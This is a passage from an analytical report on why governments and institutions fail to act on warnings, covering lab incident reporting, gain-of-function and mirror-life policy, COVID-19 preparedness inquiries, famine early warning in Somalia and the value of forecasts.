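The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

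A system like this would suit the SARS laboratories, where admitting a small mistake in Singapore might have helped people in Taiwan. Because the reports are voluntary, they reveal hazards but not how common those hazards are. Compulsory reporting is better for measuring frequency, and Canada publishes annual figures from a national system of laboratory incident reports. The system also depends on somebody acting on the reports. Pirbright's staff reported and logged minor accidents, apparently without recrimination, and Merial had put its worries about the drains in writing, so more reports would have given Defra no new information.

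### Rules on risky research

American policy has recently concentrated on experiments that could make a germ more dangerous. In May 2025 the White House ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). This is work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. The order came one day before an earlier policy was due to take effect, and required a replacement within 120 days. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

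The new policy permanently bars federal money for such research. A new independent body, which agencies must set up by 18 October, will review proposals that might fall under the ban. Researchers who find that their work may have fallen under it must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise or report it may lose their funding and be barred from applying again for up to five years. Because the penalty also applies to researchers who fail to notice the danger, the policy gives them a reason to look for it.

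Researchers still have a reason not to report. If a researcher reports an unexpectedly dangerous virus and her project ends, she might lose 30 units, while the penalty for hiding it might be 100. She would then do better to hide it if the chance of discovery is below 30 per cent. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which researchers say their work is not of this kind, so audits alone wouldn't deter her even if they never missed anything, though fear of causing an outbreak might.

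The policy has a large gap, described in its own text. It can't stop privately funded work without new legislation, although institutions that take federal money must report such work. It also addresses a different problem from the one behind most of the accidents described here. The SARS laboratories held a natural virus, and Pirbright and Lanzhou were making ordinary vaccines. A ban on enhancing pathogens wouldn't have fixed the faulty drains at Pirbright, though it could prevent a much worse accident than any of these.

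### The warning about mirror bacteria

The new policy also covers mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that such a bacterium could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check. They couldn't rule out lethal infections across many species. They recommended that nobody create a mirror bacterium, even with built-in safeguards, partly because laboratory accidents happen even under high containment.

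Most of the 38 authors were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health the following year that, to the best of their knowledge, all research with that goal had stopped. By then, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against creating mirror life unless new research showed it to be safe.

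As the ignorance view predicts, people learned of a danger and changed course before any law required it. But they gave up very little. The technology was at least ten years away, no company was selling a product that depended on it, and chemists could make the useful mirror molecules in other ways. A mirror bacterium would also threaten the people who made it, so a country or laboratory would have little to gain by building one first. The researchers' assurance can't cover secret work. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want the United States to start on legislation and treaties now, because both take a long time.

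The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers think calls for a moratorium are premature when nobody knows whether the technology will work. Researchers disagree more about the steps that lead towards a mirror bacterium. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which makes them promising as drugs, and Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on most of that work. But they want to stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. The blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) says that by September 2025 *Nature* was reporting a heated debate about where the limits should be. Drawing that line will become harder if companies come to depend on research close to it.

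## Pandemic warnings and the response to COVID-19

About three months before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board warned that the world wasn't ready for a fast-moving airborne pandemic that could kill up to 80 million people. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up the board as an independent monitor, according to CEPI's *A World at Risk*. Wherever the virus came from, governments' decisions affected how many people it killed. The question is whether governments lacked warnings or lacked a reason to act on them.

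If governments failed through ignorance, they misjudged the danger or their own readiness, and we would expect them to have acted promptly once they knew better. If bad incentives were to blame, they would have accepted the warnings but left the work undone, because voters wouldn't notice the difference. If the failure was organisational, advice would have got lost between agencies. If incentives produced the ignorance, governments would have neglected the testing and surveillance that could have revealed bad news.

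### What was on record before 2020

The British exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic in October 2016, according to the official report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2017). The report praises the country's emergency command structures but describes its plans, policies and capability as insufficient (copy in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). It also raises doubts about whether social care could cope, according to The London Economic.

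Cygnus produced 22 recommendations under four headings: planning how central government would work with local responders, preparing emergency legislation, studying how the public would react, and finding ways to expand services quickly. According to the UK government's *Annex A*, the government accepted all 22 and acted on each, though that doesn't mean it finished the work. NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service trusts, summarises the inquiry's later finding that Britain's preparations were inadequate for the pandemic that came, and that the number of institutions involved had complicated planning.

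The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, was a series of simulations that ended with a four-day one in August 2019 (City of Chicago, 2019). In the scenario, travellers spread a new influenza virus from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. The online summary *Crimson Contagion* says the exercise showed that the federal government lacked the money to respond and that participants were unsure which agency was responsible for what. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. But the health department's official account, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading.

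The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) called for seven urgent actions in areas including funding, research and international coordination. The board also reviewed the advice that followed the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 to 2016 Ebola outbreak. It found that governments had carried out many of the recommendations poorly or not at all, and blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect" (quoted in Altinget's *World at risk of pandemics, warns global monitoring board*).

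Even an eager government could have done little in the few months after Crimson Contagion or the board's report, so inaction then is weak evidence that governments were unwilling to act. Inaction after Cygnus is stronger evidence, because Britain had more than three years to respond, and the neglect of advice from earlier epidemics is stronger still.

### What governments did not know

These warnings predicted a pandemic, but not what kind. They were enough to justify buying masks and building laboratories. But deciding when to close schools required facts about the new virus, and in January 2020 scientists had few of them.

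Both exercises were based on an influenza pandemic. Britain's pandemic strategy, written in 2011, treated a new influenza virus as almost impossible to contain, so planners concentrated on coping with the sick. That made it easier to overlook that testing and contact tracing might stop an outbreak.

Scientists also disagreed about how the new virus spread. In late January, German doctors reported that a visitor from Shanghai had infected colleagues before she felt ill. She turned out to have had mild symptoms, which weakened the report, but later evidence showed that people without symptoms did spread the virus. On 28 March the WHO wrongly told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne.

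Some knowledge existed but was passed on slowly. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that on 11 February 2020 one research group published an estimate of the share of infected people who would die. The government's modelling committee didn't report an agreed estimate until after 1 March, because it wanted comparable results from several independent groups. Checking a calculation this way is usually sensible, as the Castle Bravo test showed, but in a fast-growing epidemic it can delay the response by weeks.

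The British government also didn't know how many people had the virus, because it had too little capacity to test for it. This ignorance was partly the result of earlier choices about what to build. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* adds that the health department gave misleading assurances, and that many people believed the country was well prepared. But the government already had Cygnus's finding that the country was not.

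### A ranking that seemed to fail

In October 2019 a group of mostly American researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their preparedness for epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that by October 2020 countries with higher scores had tended to report more deaths per person. The correlation was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. New Zealand and Vietnam, which ranked 35th and 50th, had done well.

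Baum and colleagues give ten possible reasons, among them that the index left out political leadership and measured countries' capacities rather than whether they would use them. The United States, for example, scored highly for training epidemiologists, but political interference stopped its disease control agency from applying their work. The index was right that the world as a whole was poorly prepared. The average score was only 40, and fewer than 5 per cent of countries reached the top tier for responding rapidly.

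One reply is that well-prepared countries counted more of their cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that a 10 per cent higher preparedness score was associated with a 15 per cent higher share of infections recorded. Rich countries also have more old people, whom the virus was much more likely to kill.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A country with 15,000 excess deaths and 10,000 predicted deaths would have a ratio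 of 1.5. The correlation between the index and excess death rates was 0.11 before the correction for age and −0.39 after it, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths once age was taken into account.

That result is fragile. It disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the WHO or The Economist. Their main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, which its makers compiled during the pandemic. Some of the researchers worked for organisations behind the index.

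The details are more revealing than the total.

| Part of the index | Correlation with the age-adjusted death ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Rehearsing response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

General competence predicted survival better than most measures specific to epidemics. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study of 177 countries, adjusted the rates to make countries comparable and found no link between the index and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. But countries where people trusted one another had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising it to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 40 per cent of the world's infections (uncertainty range 24 to 51 per cent).

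Staying at home resembles the coordination game from the start of this report, because a person has more reason to do it if she expects her neighbours to do the same. Teaching people about the virus doesn't lead them to expect that their neighbours will stay at home.

### Why a government might not prepare

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how American voters respond to federal spending on floods, storms and other natural disasters. They compared spending with presidential election results in more than 3,000 counties from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide swings from one election to the next.

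Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, even when projects started and finished within a single presidential term.

Yet spending on preparedness saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing this spending by 1 per cent, or $6.7 million, over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Preparations such as flood walls also reduce damage in later cycles. Healy and Malhotra assumed that preparations wear out at 6 per cent a year and discounted future savings at 4 per cent a year, which brings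 the total saved to about $15 for each dollar spent.

The estimate's standard error implies that the saving within one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project might be less useful than those the government chose first. Even the low figure exceeds the cost, but none of these projects was designed for a pandemic.

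Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may not reward preparedness because they can't see what would have happened without it. If so, ignorance among voters creates bad incentives for politicians. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a later study that supports this. In that study, people opposed spending on preparedness mainly because they lacked information or had misconceptions about its advantages. Between 1985 and 2010, preparedness received only 3 per cent of federal disaster spending.

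American spending on epidemics followed a similar pattern. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding during the Ebola outbreak, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. Some of it went to the office that later ran Crimson Contagion, so money approved in a panic can still pay for preparation.

Governments also have a reason to keep quiet about an outbreak. Suppose a government discovers a new disease that has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a pandemic, which would cost the country 100 units and the rest of the world 5,000. Reporting it at once would prevent the pandemic, but other countries would impose travel bans that cost the country 20. Silence costs the country only 10 on average, so the government says nothing, although the average cost to the world as a whole is 510. It would report the disease if other governments promised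 to pay 15 of the 20. It would also report without compensation if it thought the chance of a pandemic was 30 per cent.

The assumption of travel bans is realistic. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days many countries stopped flights from southern Africa.

Once vaccines existed, governments competed for them. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that too many countries had to wait while others got far more than they needed, according to Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026). Ignorance explains some of the surplus, because nobody knew in mid-2020 which vaccines would work, so it was prudent to order several. It doesn't explain why governments kept spare doses after they knew which ones worked. A leader who sends vaccines abroad while her own voters are still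 waiting takes a political risk, even if she understands that the virus can mutate elsewhere and return.

### What the inquiries found

The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in May 2021 that the WHO could have done so about a week earlier. It called February 2020 a lost month because too many countries waited to see what would happen instead of acting. *The Global Health Security Index*, an article on the index of that name, attributes such delays to leaders in many countries who underestimated the virus and to others who resisted measures that might frighten people or harm the economy.

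The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged the response of the country's four governments "too little, too late". It found that the early response lacked both information and urgency. It thought the mandatory lockdown that began on 23 March 2020 should have started a week earlier, and cited modelling by Ferguson's group suggesting this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48 per cent of first-wave deaths.

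Ferguson estimated that infections in mid-March were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days, which means they were multiplying by between 3.2 and 3.7 every week. Stopping that growth a week sooner would prevent roughly 70 per cent of the later infections. A lower figure, such as 48 per cent, makes sense if people were already avoiding one another before the law required it.

This is also the estimate's weak point, because nobody can observe how people would have behaved under different rules. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, to the inquiry's claim that modelling had "established" the figure. Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word was too definitive. He stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, because it rested on all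 the evidence rather than one model.

The academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson go further and accuse the inquiry of presenting speculation as fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 per cent on average. That average doesn't show how much timing matters, because a late lockdown may prevent few deaths where an early one would have prevented many. But it is a reason to doubt an effect as large as 48 per cent.

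Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that British statistics tended to exaggerate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the measures against it. If they are right, misleading statistics pushed the government towards restrictions, and an explanation based on ignorance would have to account for mistakes in both directions.

The autumn of 2020 is a better test of whether ignorance or bad incentives were to blame than the spring, which looks clearer in hindsight than it was. By autumn, governments knew how dangerous the virus was and how quickly it could spread, but they faced much the same political pressures. The inquiry found that the UK government imposed only weak restrictions in England despite warnings. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to tighten its rules but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week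 lockdown. In Northern Ireland, advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions, but divided ministers chose four.

This seems to count against the view that ignorance was the main problem. A minister who orders a lockdown gets blamed for closed businesses, while the people whose lives it saves never find out. However, lockdowns did harm, and a minister could have delayed one after honestly weighing that harm. The Scottish government also faced an electorate, yet it quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. When the Delta variant arrived in 2021, all four governments postponed their plans to relax the rules. The inquiry attributes this to experience.

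The inquiry also found that the UK Cabinet was often left out of decisions and that the centre of government had a "toxic and chaotic culture".

### Places that had lived through SARS

Taiwan's response was among the quickest. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, it had created a national command centre for epidemics with strong legal powers. Its officials began inspecting passengers arriving from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and it recorded only seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. After MERS, a different coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its laws so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly and officials could trace contacts using phone and payment records.

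The medical facts about these diseases can't explain the advantage, because scientists everywhere could read them. One fact was even misleading. SARS patients mostly infected others once they were visibly ill, so a country that expected the same of COVID-19 would have looked for fevers and missed infected people without symptoms. But experience taught officials that they could stop a coronavirus outbreak, whereas British planners were thinking about influenza.

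The larger difference seems to have been political. Taiwan and South Korea already had the laws, and many of their citizens, who remembered the last epidemic, were willing to accept intrusive measures. Their leaders could expect voters to punish a slow response more than an excessive one.

Experience of an epidemic doesn't always make governments better prepared for the next one. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, and a commission of inquiry there advised officials not to wait for scientific certainty before protecting people. In 2019 the government nevertheless threw away about two million expired masks from an emergency stockpile. China suffered most from SARS and afterwards built an online system for reporting unusual infections. Yet in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues about the new disease. The reporting system was of little use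 while local officials had more reason to fear reporting bad news than keeping quiet about it.

New Zealand did well against COVID-19 without having had a serious SARS outbreak. Baum and colleagues credit its political leadership and point out that an island country can close its borders. With so few places to compare, we can't separate the effect of experience with SARS from the effects of geography and competent government.

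### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. They left its most contentious part to an annex that is still unfinished. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce during a pandemic, as Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) explains. At least half of that share would be free and the rest affordably priced, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article by a partisan critic of the treaty.

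This exchange would give countries a reason to share what they find, though it wouldn't compensate them for lost trade. It also involves a commitment problem. Once a country has released a virus's genetic sequence, it has nothing left to bargain with, and a rich country facing an epidemic will want to keep its vaccines. Under the agreement, manufacturers would sign binding contracts in advance to address this problem.

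The African Group, which represents African governments in the negotiations, has proposed that states or regions keep control of samples and data, and that manufacturers sign agreements before they get access, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*. That would strengthen the bargaining position of countries where outbreaks begin, but having to sign first may delay the start of companies' work on a vaccine.

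Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing what countries must do when they detect a pathogen. Another round ended in November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Countries can't sign the main agreement until they have adopted the annex. Everyone in these talks has lived through a pandemic, but they still disagree about who would get the vaccines and who would control the samples.

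In autumn 2026 United Nations members approved a declaration that lists reliable funding for preparedness among its priorities, according to Gazeta News. The United States, long the WHO's largest government donor, had left the organisation that January, so the remaining members must replace its contribution or manage with less.

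## Whether better forecasts change decisions

A forecast's usefulness depends on who receives it as well as on how accurate it is. Experts warned governments about pandemics before COVID-19, and many governments did little. But a farmer who hears that the rains will be late may well plant less.

A forecast is worth something to a decision-maker only if it could change what she does. Suppose a riverside village has a 20 per cent chance of a flood each year. Moving everyone out for the season costs 10, and a flood costs 100 if the villagers stay. Without a forecast, staying costs 20 a year on average, so they move every year and pay 10. With a perfect forecast, they move only in flood years and pay 2 a year on average, so the forecast is worth 8 a year to them.

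Now suppose that a governor in a distant city makes the decision. He loses 10 if he orders people out, mostly because of complaints, but only 8 if a flood drowns the village. He therefore does better by doing nothing, even when he is certain that a flood is coming. The forecast is worth nothing to him, although the villagers would lose 18 less a year if he acted on it.

Economists write the value of information as

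VOI = E[max *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max E[*u*(*a*, *s*)],

where *u* is the decision-maker's payoff from action *a* when the world is in state *s*, E is an average over the possible states, and "max" means choosing the best action. The first term is the average payoff for someone who learns the state before choosing, and the second is the best she can do without learning it. If the same action is best in every state, the two terms are equal and the value is zero.

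Real forecasts only change probabilities. If a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the disaster is above *C*/*L*. That threshold is 10 per cent for the villagers but 10/8, or 125 per cent, for the governor, so no forecast can make the precaution worth taking for him. If a flood cost him 40, his threshold would be 25 per cent, and a warning that raised the probability from 20 to 50 per cent would change his mind, provided he believed it.

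If ignorance is the main problem, a credible forecast should change decisions whoever receives it. If bad incentives are the main problem, a forecast should mostly change the decisions of people who bear the loss themselves. If the problem is organisational failure, we would expect to find warnings that did not get from one agency to another. If incentives produce the ignorance, we would expect officials to try to suppress the warnings.

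### Farmers, storms and heat

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana must choose their crops before they know when the monsoon will start, and a late start usually means a worse harvest. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. They offered one group a forecast of the monsoon's arrival about 40 days ahead, another insurance against a late monsoon, and the third neither. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, tests against fifty years of weather suggest that the forecast is right about 73 per cent of the time.

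That year the forecast predicted an average monsoon, which was bad news for farmers who expected an early start and good news for those who expected a late one. The table compares farmers who were offered the forecast with farmers in the third group who had similar expectations.

| What the farmer had expected | Land cultivated | Farm spending | Crop output |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | −22% | −10% (not significant) | −25% |
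| About what the forecast said | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| A late monsoon | +21% (borderline) | +31% | +22% (not significant) |

The middle row matches the theory's prediction, since the forecast gave these farmers no reason to change their plans. It was still worth having before they read it, because it might have been different.

The effect of these decisions on the farmers' profits is less clear. Heavy floods, which the forecast didn't cover, hit the region in July. Profits fell by about 40 per cent among farmers who had expected an early monsoon, though that estimate is imprecise. They didn't clearly rise among those who had expected a late one. However, food consumption per person was 7 per cent higher across all the farmers offered the forecast.

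Hurricane forecasts also reach people who will suffer if they ignore them. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022. Counties where forecasters expected hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protective measures than counties where they expected weaker winds. Molina and Rudik also compared counties that had the same wind and rain but different forecasts, and found that underestimating the wind by 10 metres per second added about $220 million to a county's damage and $20 million to federal spending on recovery.

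After the disastrous hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, the government started a programme to improve these forecasts. Errors in predicted wind speed ranged from 13 to 20 miles per hour before 2007 and have stayed between 9 and 13 since 2013, according to NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*. Molina and Rudik estimate that the improvement cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19 per cent, or about $2 billion per storm.

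The federal officials who released the money mostly didn't live in the threatened counties, and American voters seem to give presidents no credit for preparing for disasters. But a hurricane three days from land gets heavy television coverage, so an official who ignores it can expect blame within the week. The government also has a financial reason to prepare, because it pays for part of the recovery.

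Heat and cold kill people too, and here the person who hears the forecast is often the one at risk. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine 2023) matched deaths in the mainland United States from 2005 to 2017 with the temperature forecasts issued the day before. More people died when the forecast had been too mild, but deaths didn't fall when it had been too extreme.

That asymmetry is why accuracy saves lives. Suppose forecasts err equally often in each direction. If a forecast that was too mild caused four extra deaths and one that was too extreme prevented four, the errors would cancel out and better forecasts would save nobody on average. If the forecast that was too extreme prevented none, each error would cause two extra deaths on average. Shrader and his co-authors estimate that halving the typical error would save 2,200 lives a year. After subtracting what people spend acting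 on forecasts, they value the improvement at $2.1 billion a year. *More accurate weather forecast and mortality*, a summary of the work by Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, compares this kind of benefit with the National Weather Service's whole budget, about $1 billion a year.

All three studies found that people acted on forecasts, though only the Indian one was a randomised trial. But somebody has to pay for the forecasts, and Burlig and her colleagues point out that seasonal forecasts are a public good, so private companies produce too few of them.

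### Famine in Somalia

Famine forecasts mostly go to people who won't go hungry. On 20 July 2011 the United Nations declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, put the death toll at about 258,000 and call the earlier warnings "sufficient, timely, and robust".

The warnings became more specific over eleven months. In August 2010 FEWS NET, a famine warning network funded by the American government, predicted poor rains, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). ENN, a nutrition network, quotes a call from that December for aid agencies and donors to prepare immediately. In March 2011 FEWS NET predicted local famines in southern Somalia if the next rains failed badly. Aid rose sharply only after famine was declared, which by definition meant people were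 already starving to death.

In *Managing Famine Risk*, Bailey argues that delay is "often a politically rational strategy" for governments. Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group that Western governments were trying to weaken, controlled much of southern Somalia. Donors risked criticism if they sent food early and al-Shabaab seized it, and they could hope that another donor would pay instead. They had halved their aid over the previous three years. American anti-terrorism law also made aid workers fear prosecution if supplies went astray. The money and risk involved raised donor governments' threshold for acting, as did the fact that the people who would die if they didn't act had no vote in their elections.

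Some people inside those governments had understood the danger. DFAT's *The Australian response*, an official evaluation, found that Australian staff in Nairobi and Canberra saw early in 2011 that the situation was deteriorating and tried to get money to respond. They got some, including $3 million in March, but Australia did not respond on a large scale until July.

Incentives in donor countries weren't the only obstacle. Seal and Bailey say that decision-makers struggled with forecasts given as probabilities and that nobody gave them definite estimates of how many people would die. The World Food Programme, the UN's main food agency, had pulled out of southern Somalia in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. Other agencies made no plan to replace it, which was an organisational failure. More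 money would not have got aid to everyone, though the Red Cross and some Islamic charities could still work there.

Governments of countries at risk sometimes have a reason to hide a famine. Bailey reports that Ethiopia routinely revised down estimates of how much food aid it needed. During Niger's food crisis in 2005, the president refused to admit there was one and said that his people looked well fed.

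### The same warnings six years later

When another drought threatened Somalia in 2016 and 2017, aid agencies relied on the same two warning services as in 2011, but donors acted sooner. *The 2017 pre-famine response in Somalia* (Clayton, Ibrahim and Yusuf 2019) reports that by March 2017 donors had committed or pledged half of the money requested, and that by August agencies were reaching 3 million people a month. No famine followed. Britain gave £170 million that year. Donors may each wait for another to pay, but a review for DFID, Britain's aid ministry, says that early British funding encouraged other donors.

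The warning systems had barely changed, so the difference must lie mostly in how people responded to them. Many of those involved remembered 2011, and charities lobbied donors in a dozen capitals. Somalia also had a stronger government, which had taken back some areas from al-Shabaab. The National Interest's opinion article *Somalia's 2022 Famine Is Predicted and Preventable* credits donors with adopting a "no regret" policy that put speed ahead of caution. Donors that had doubted the forecasts in 2011 also had better reason to believe them in 2017. The comparison supports the incentives explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from lower political risk and how much from greater trust and easier access.

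The response was still late. Somalia's aid organisations commissioned a review from Clayton and her co-authors, who say that large programmes should have started in 2016, and that very few agencies trusted the early warnings enough to act decisively before the famine alerts came. Chatham House's *How to bolster food security through global early-warning systems* (2025) recommends steady funding for forecasting, compatible data systems and clearer mandates for forecasting organisations. Those changes should help when warnings are conflicting or confusing, but they would have helped less in 2011, when the warnings were clear and aid was politically awkward.

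### Nevado del Ruiz

In early October 1985 scientists in Colombia released a hazard map showing that mudflows from Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano that had shown signs of activity for almost a year, could reach the town of Armero. On the evening of 13 November an eruption melted part of the ice, and about two and a half hours later mud buried most of the town. Some 23,000 people died in the disaster. Many could have walked to higher ground if they had left when the eruption began.

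The volcanologist Barry Voight later blamed misjudgement, indecision and bureaucratic short-sightedness. In his account, the authorities didn't want to risk the economic and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm, so they waited too long for more certainty. They resemble the governor in the example, except that their threshold for acting, though too high, could have been reached. They might well have ordered people out if they had been sure that the mud was coming that night.

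The people of Armero had strong reason to leave, but they couldn't respond to a danger they hadn't heard about or didn't believe in. Ignorance and incentives therefore both contributed to the disaster. A map also shows only where the mud will go, not when, so acting on the map alone would have meant evacuating the town for months.

### When allies didn't believe the warning

From the autumn of 2021 the United States warned its allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. It shared intelligence with them and, unusually, published some of it. Britain largely agreed. France and Germany could see the same troops gathering at the border but doubted that President Putin would order a full invasion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February 2022 and had to leave by road.

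France's most senior military officer explained soon afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia far too much harm. Its analysts had estimated the harm well but mistakenly expected it to deter Russia from invading. American planners had made a similar mistake about Japan before Pearl Harbor. The allies also remembered that American intelligence about Iraqi weapons had been wrong in 2003.

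Doubt was convenient for some of them, though some of it may still have been honest. Germany bought much of its gas from Russia, and accepting the warning would have made that policy look reckless. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, played down the danger in public. He told the Washington Post in August 2022 that a public warning the previous autumn would have cost the country $7 billion a month, as people and money left.

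It is also unclear what greater belief in the warning would have achieved. The Americans were sure enough to warn the world, but they couldn't deter the invasion, and they limited the weapons they sent beforehand, partly because they feared provoking Russia. Many of their experts also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Greater belief would probably have led to earlier evacuations and more weapons, but the countries that believed the warning still had to weigh the risk of a wider war.

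### Forecasting tournaments

One way to address decision-makers' disbelief in forecasts is to keep score, so that they know whose forecasts to trust. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events such as an election result or a ceasefire, and the organisers compare these with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

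IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a large forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers did so well that the agency dropped the other university teams after two years. Less than an hour of training improved volunteers' scores by roughly a tenth, and working in teams also helped. The best forecasters, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, stayed good from year to year instead of falling back to the average.

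In a study published in 2025, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested almost 2,000 national security officials and found that they were heavily overconfident but that two minutes of training made them noticeably better.

It is hard to find a government that changed a decision because of a forecasting tournament. The American intelligence services ran a prediction market for their own staff for about ten years and closed it in 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Friedman and Michael Horowitz studied what went wrong and mostly blamed bureaucratic obstacles rather than inaccurate forecasts. Britain opened a forecasting platform for its own officials in the same year. High use of the platform would show that officials are interested, but not that ministers act on the forecasts.

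A more accurate forecast may not change the decision. Suppose an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening. A forecast of 40 per cent will get an average Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 30 per cent. The 30 per cent forecast is better, but it leads to a different choice only if the decision-maker's threshold for acting lies between 30 and 40 per cent. A minister may also need to know how her actions would change the chance of war, whereas most tournament questions are only about whether an event will happen.

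This gives sceptics a reason to doubt that forecasting deserves more money. If a tournament costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of changing a decision, the change has to be worth at least $100 million to justify the expense. Some government decisions are worth far more than that, so a tournament could still be worth funding. But the 1 per cent is a guess, and supporters of tournaments have measured accuracy far more carefully than influence. The case for the hurricane programme is stronger because Molina and Rudik could trace lower damage to better forecasts.

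### Agreeing on the payment beforehand

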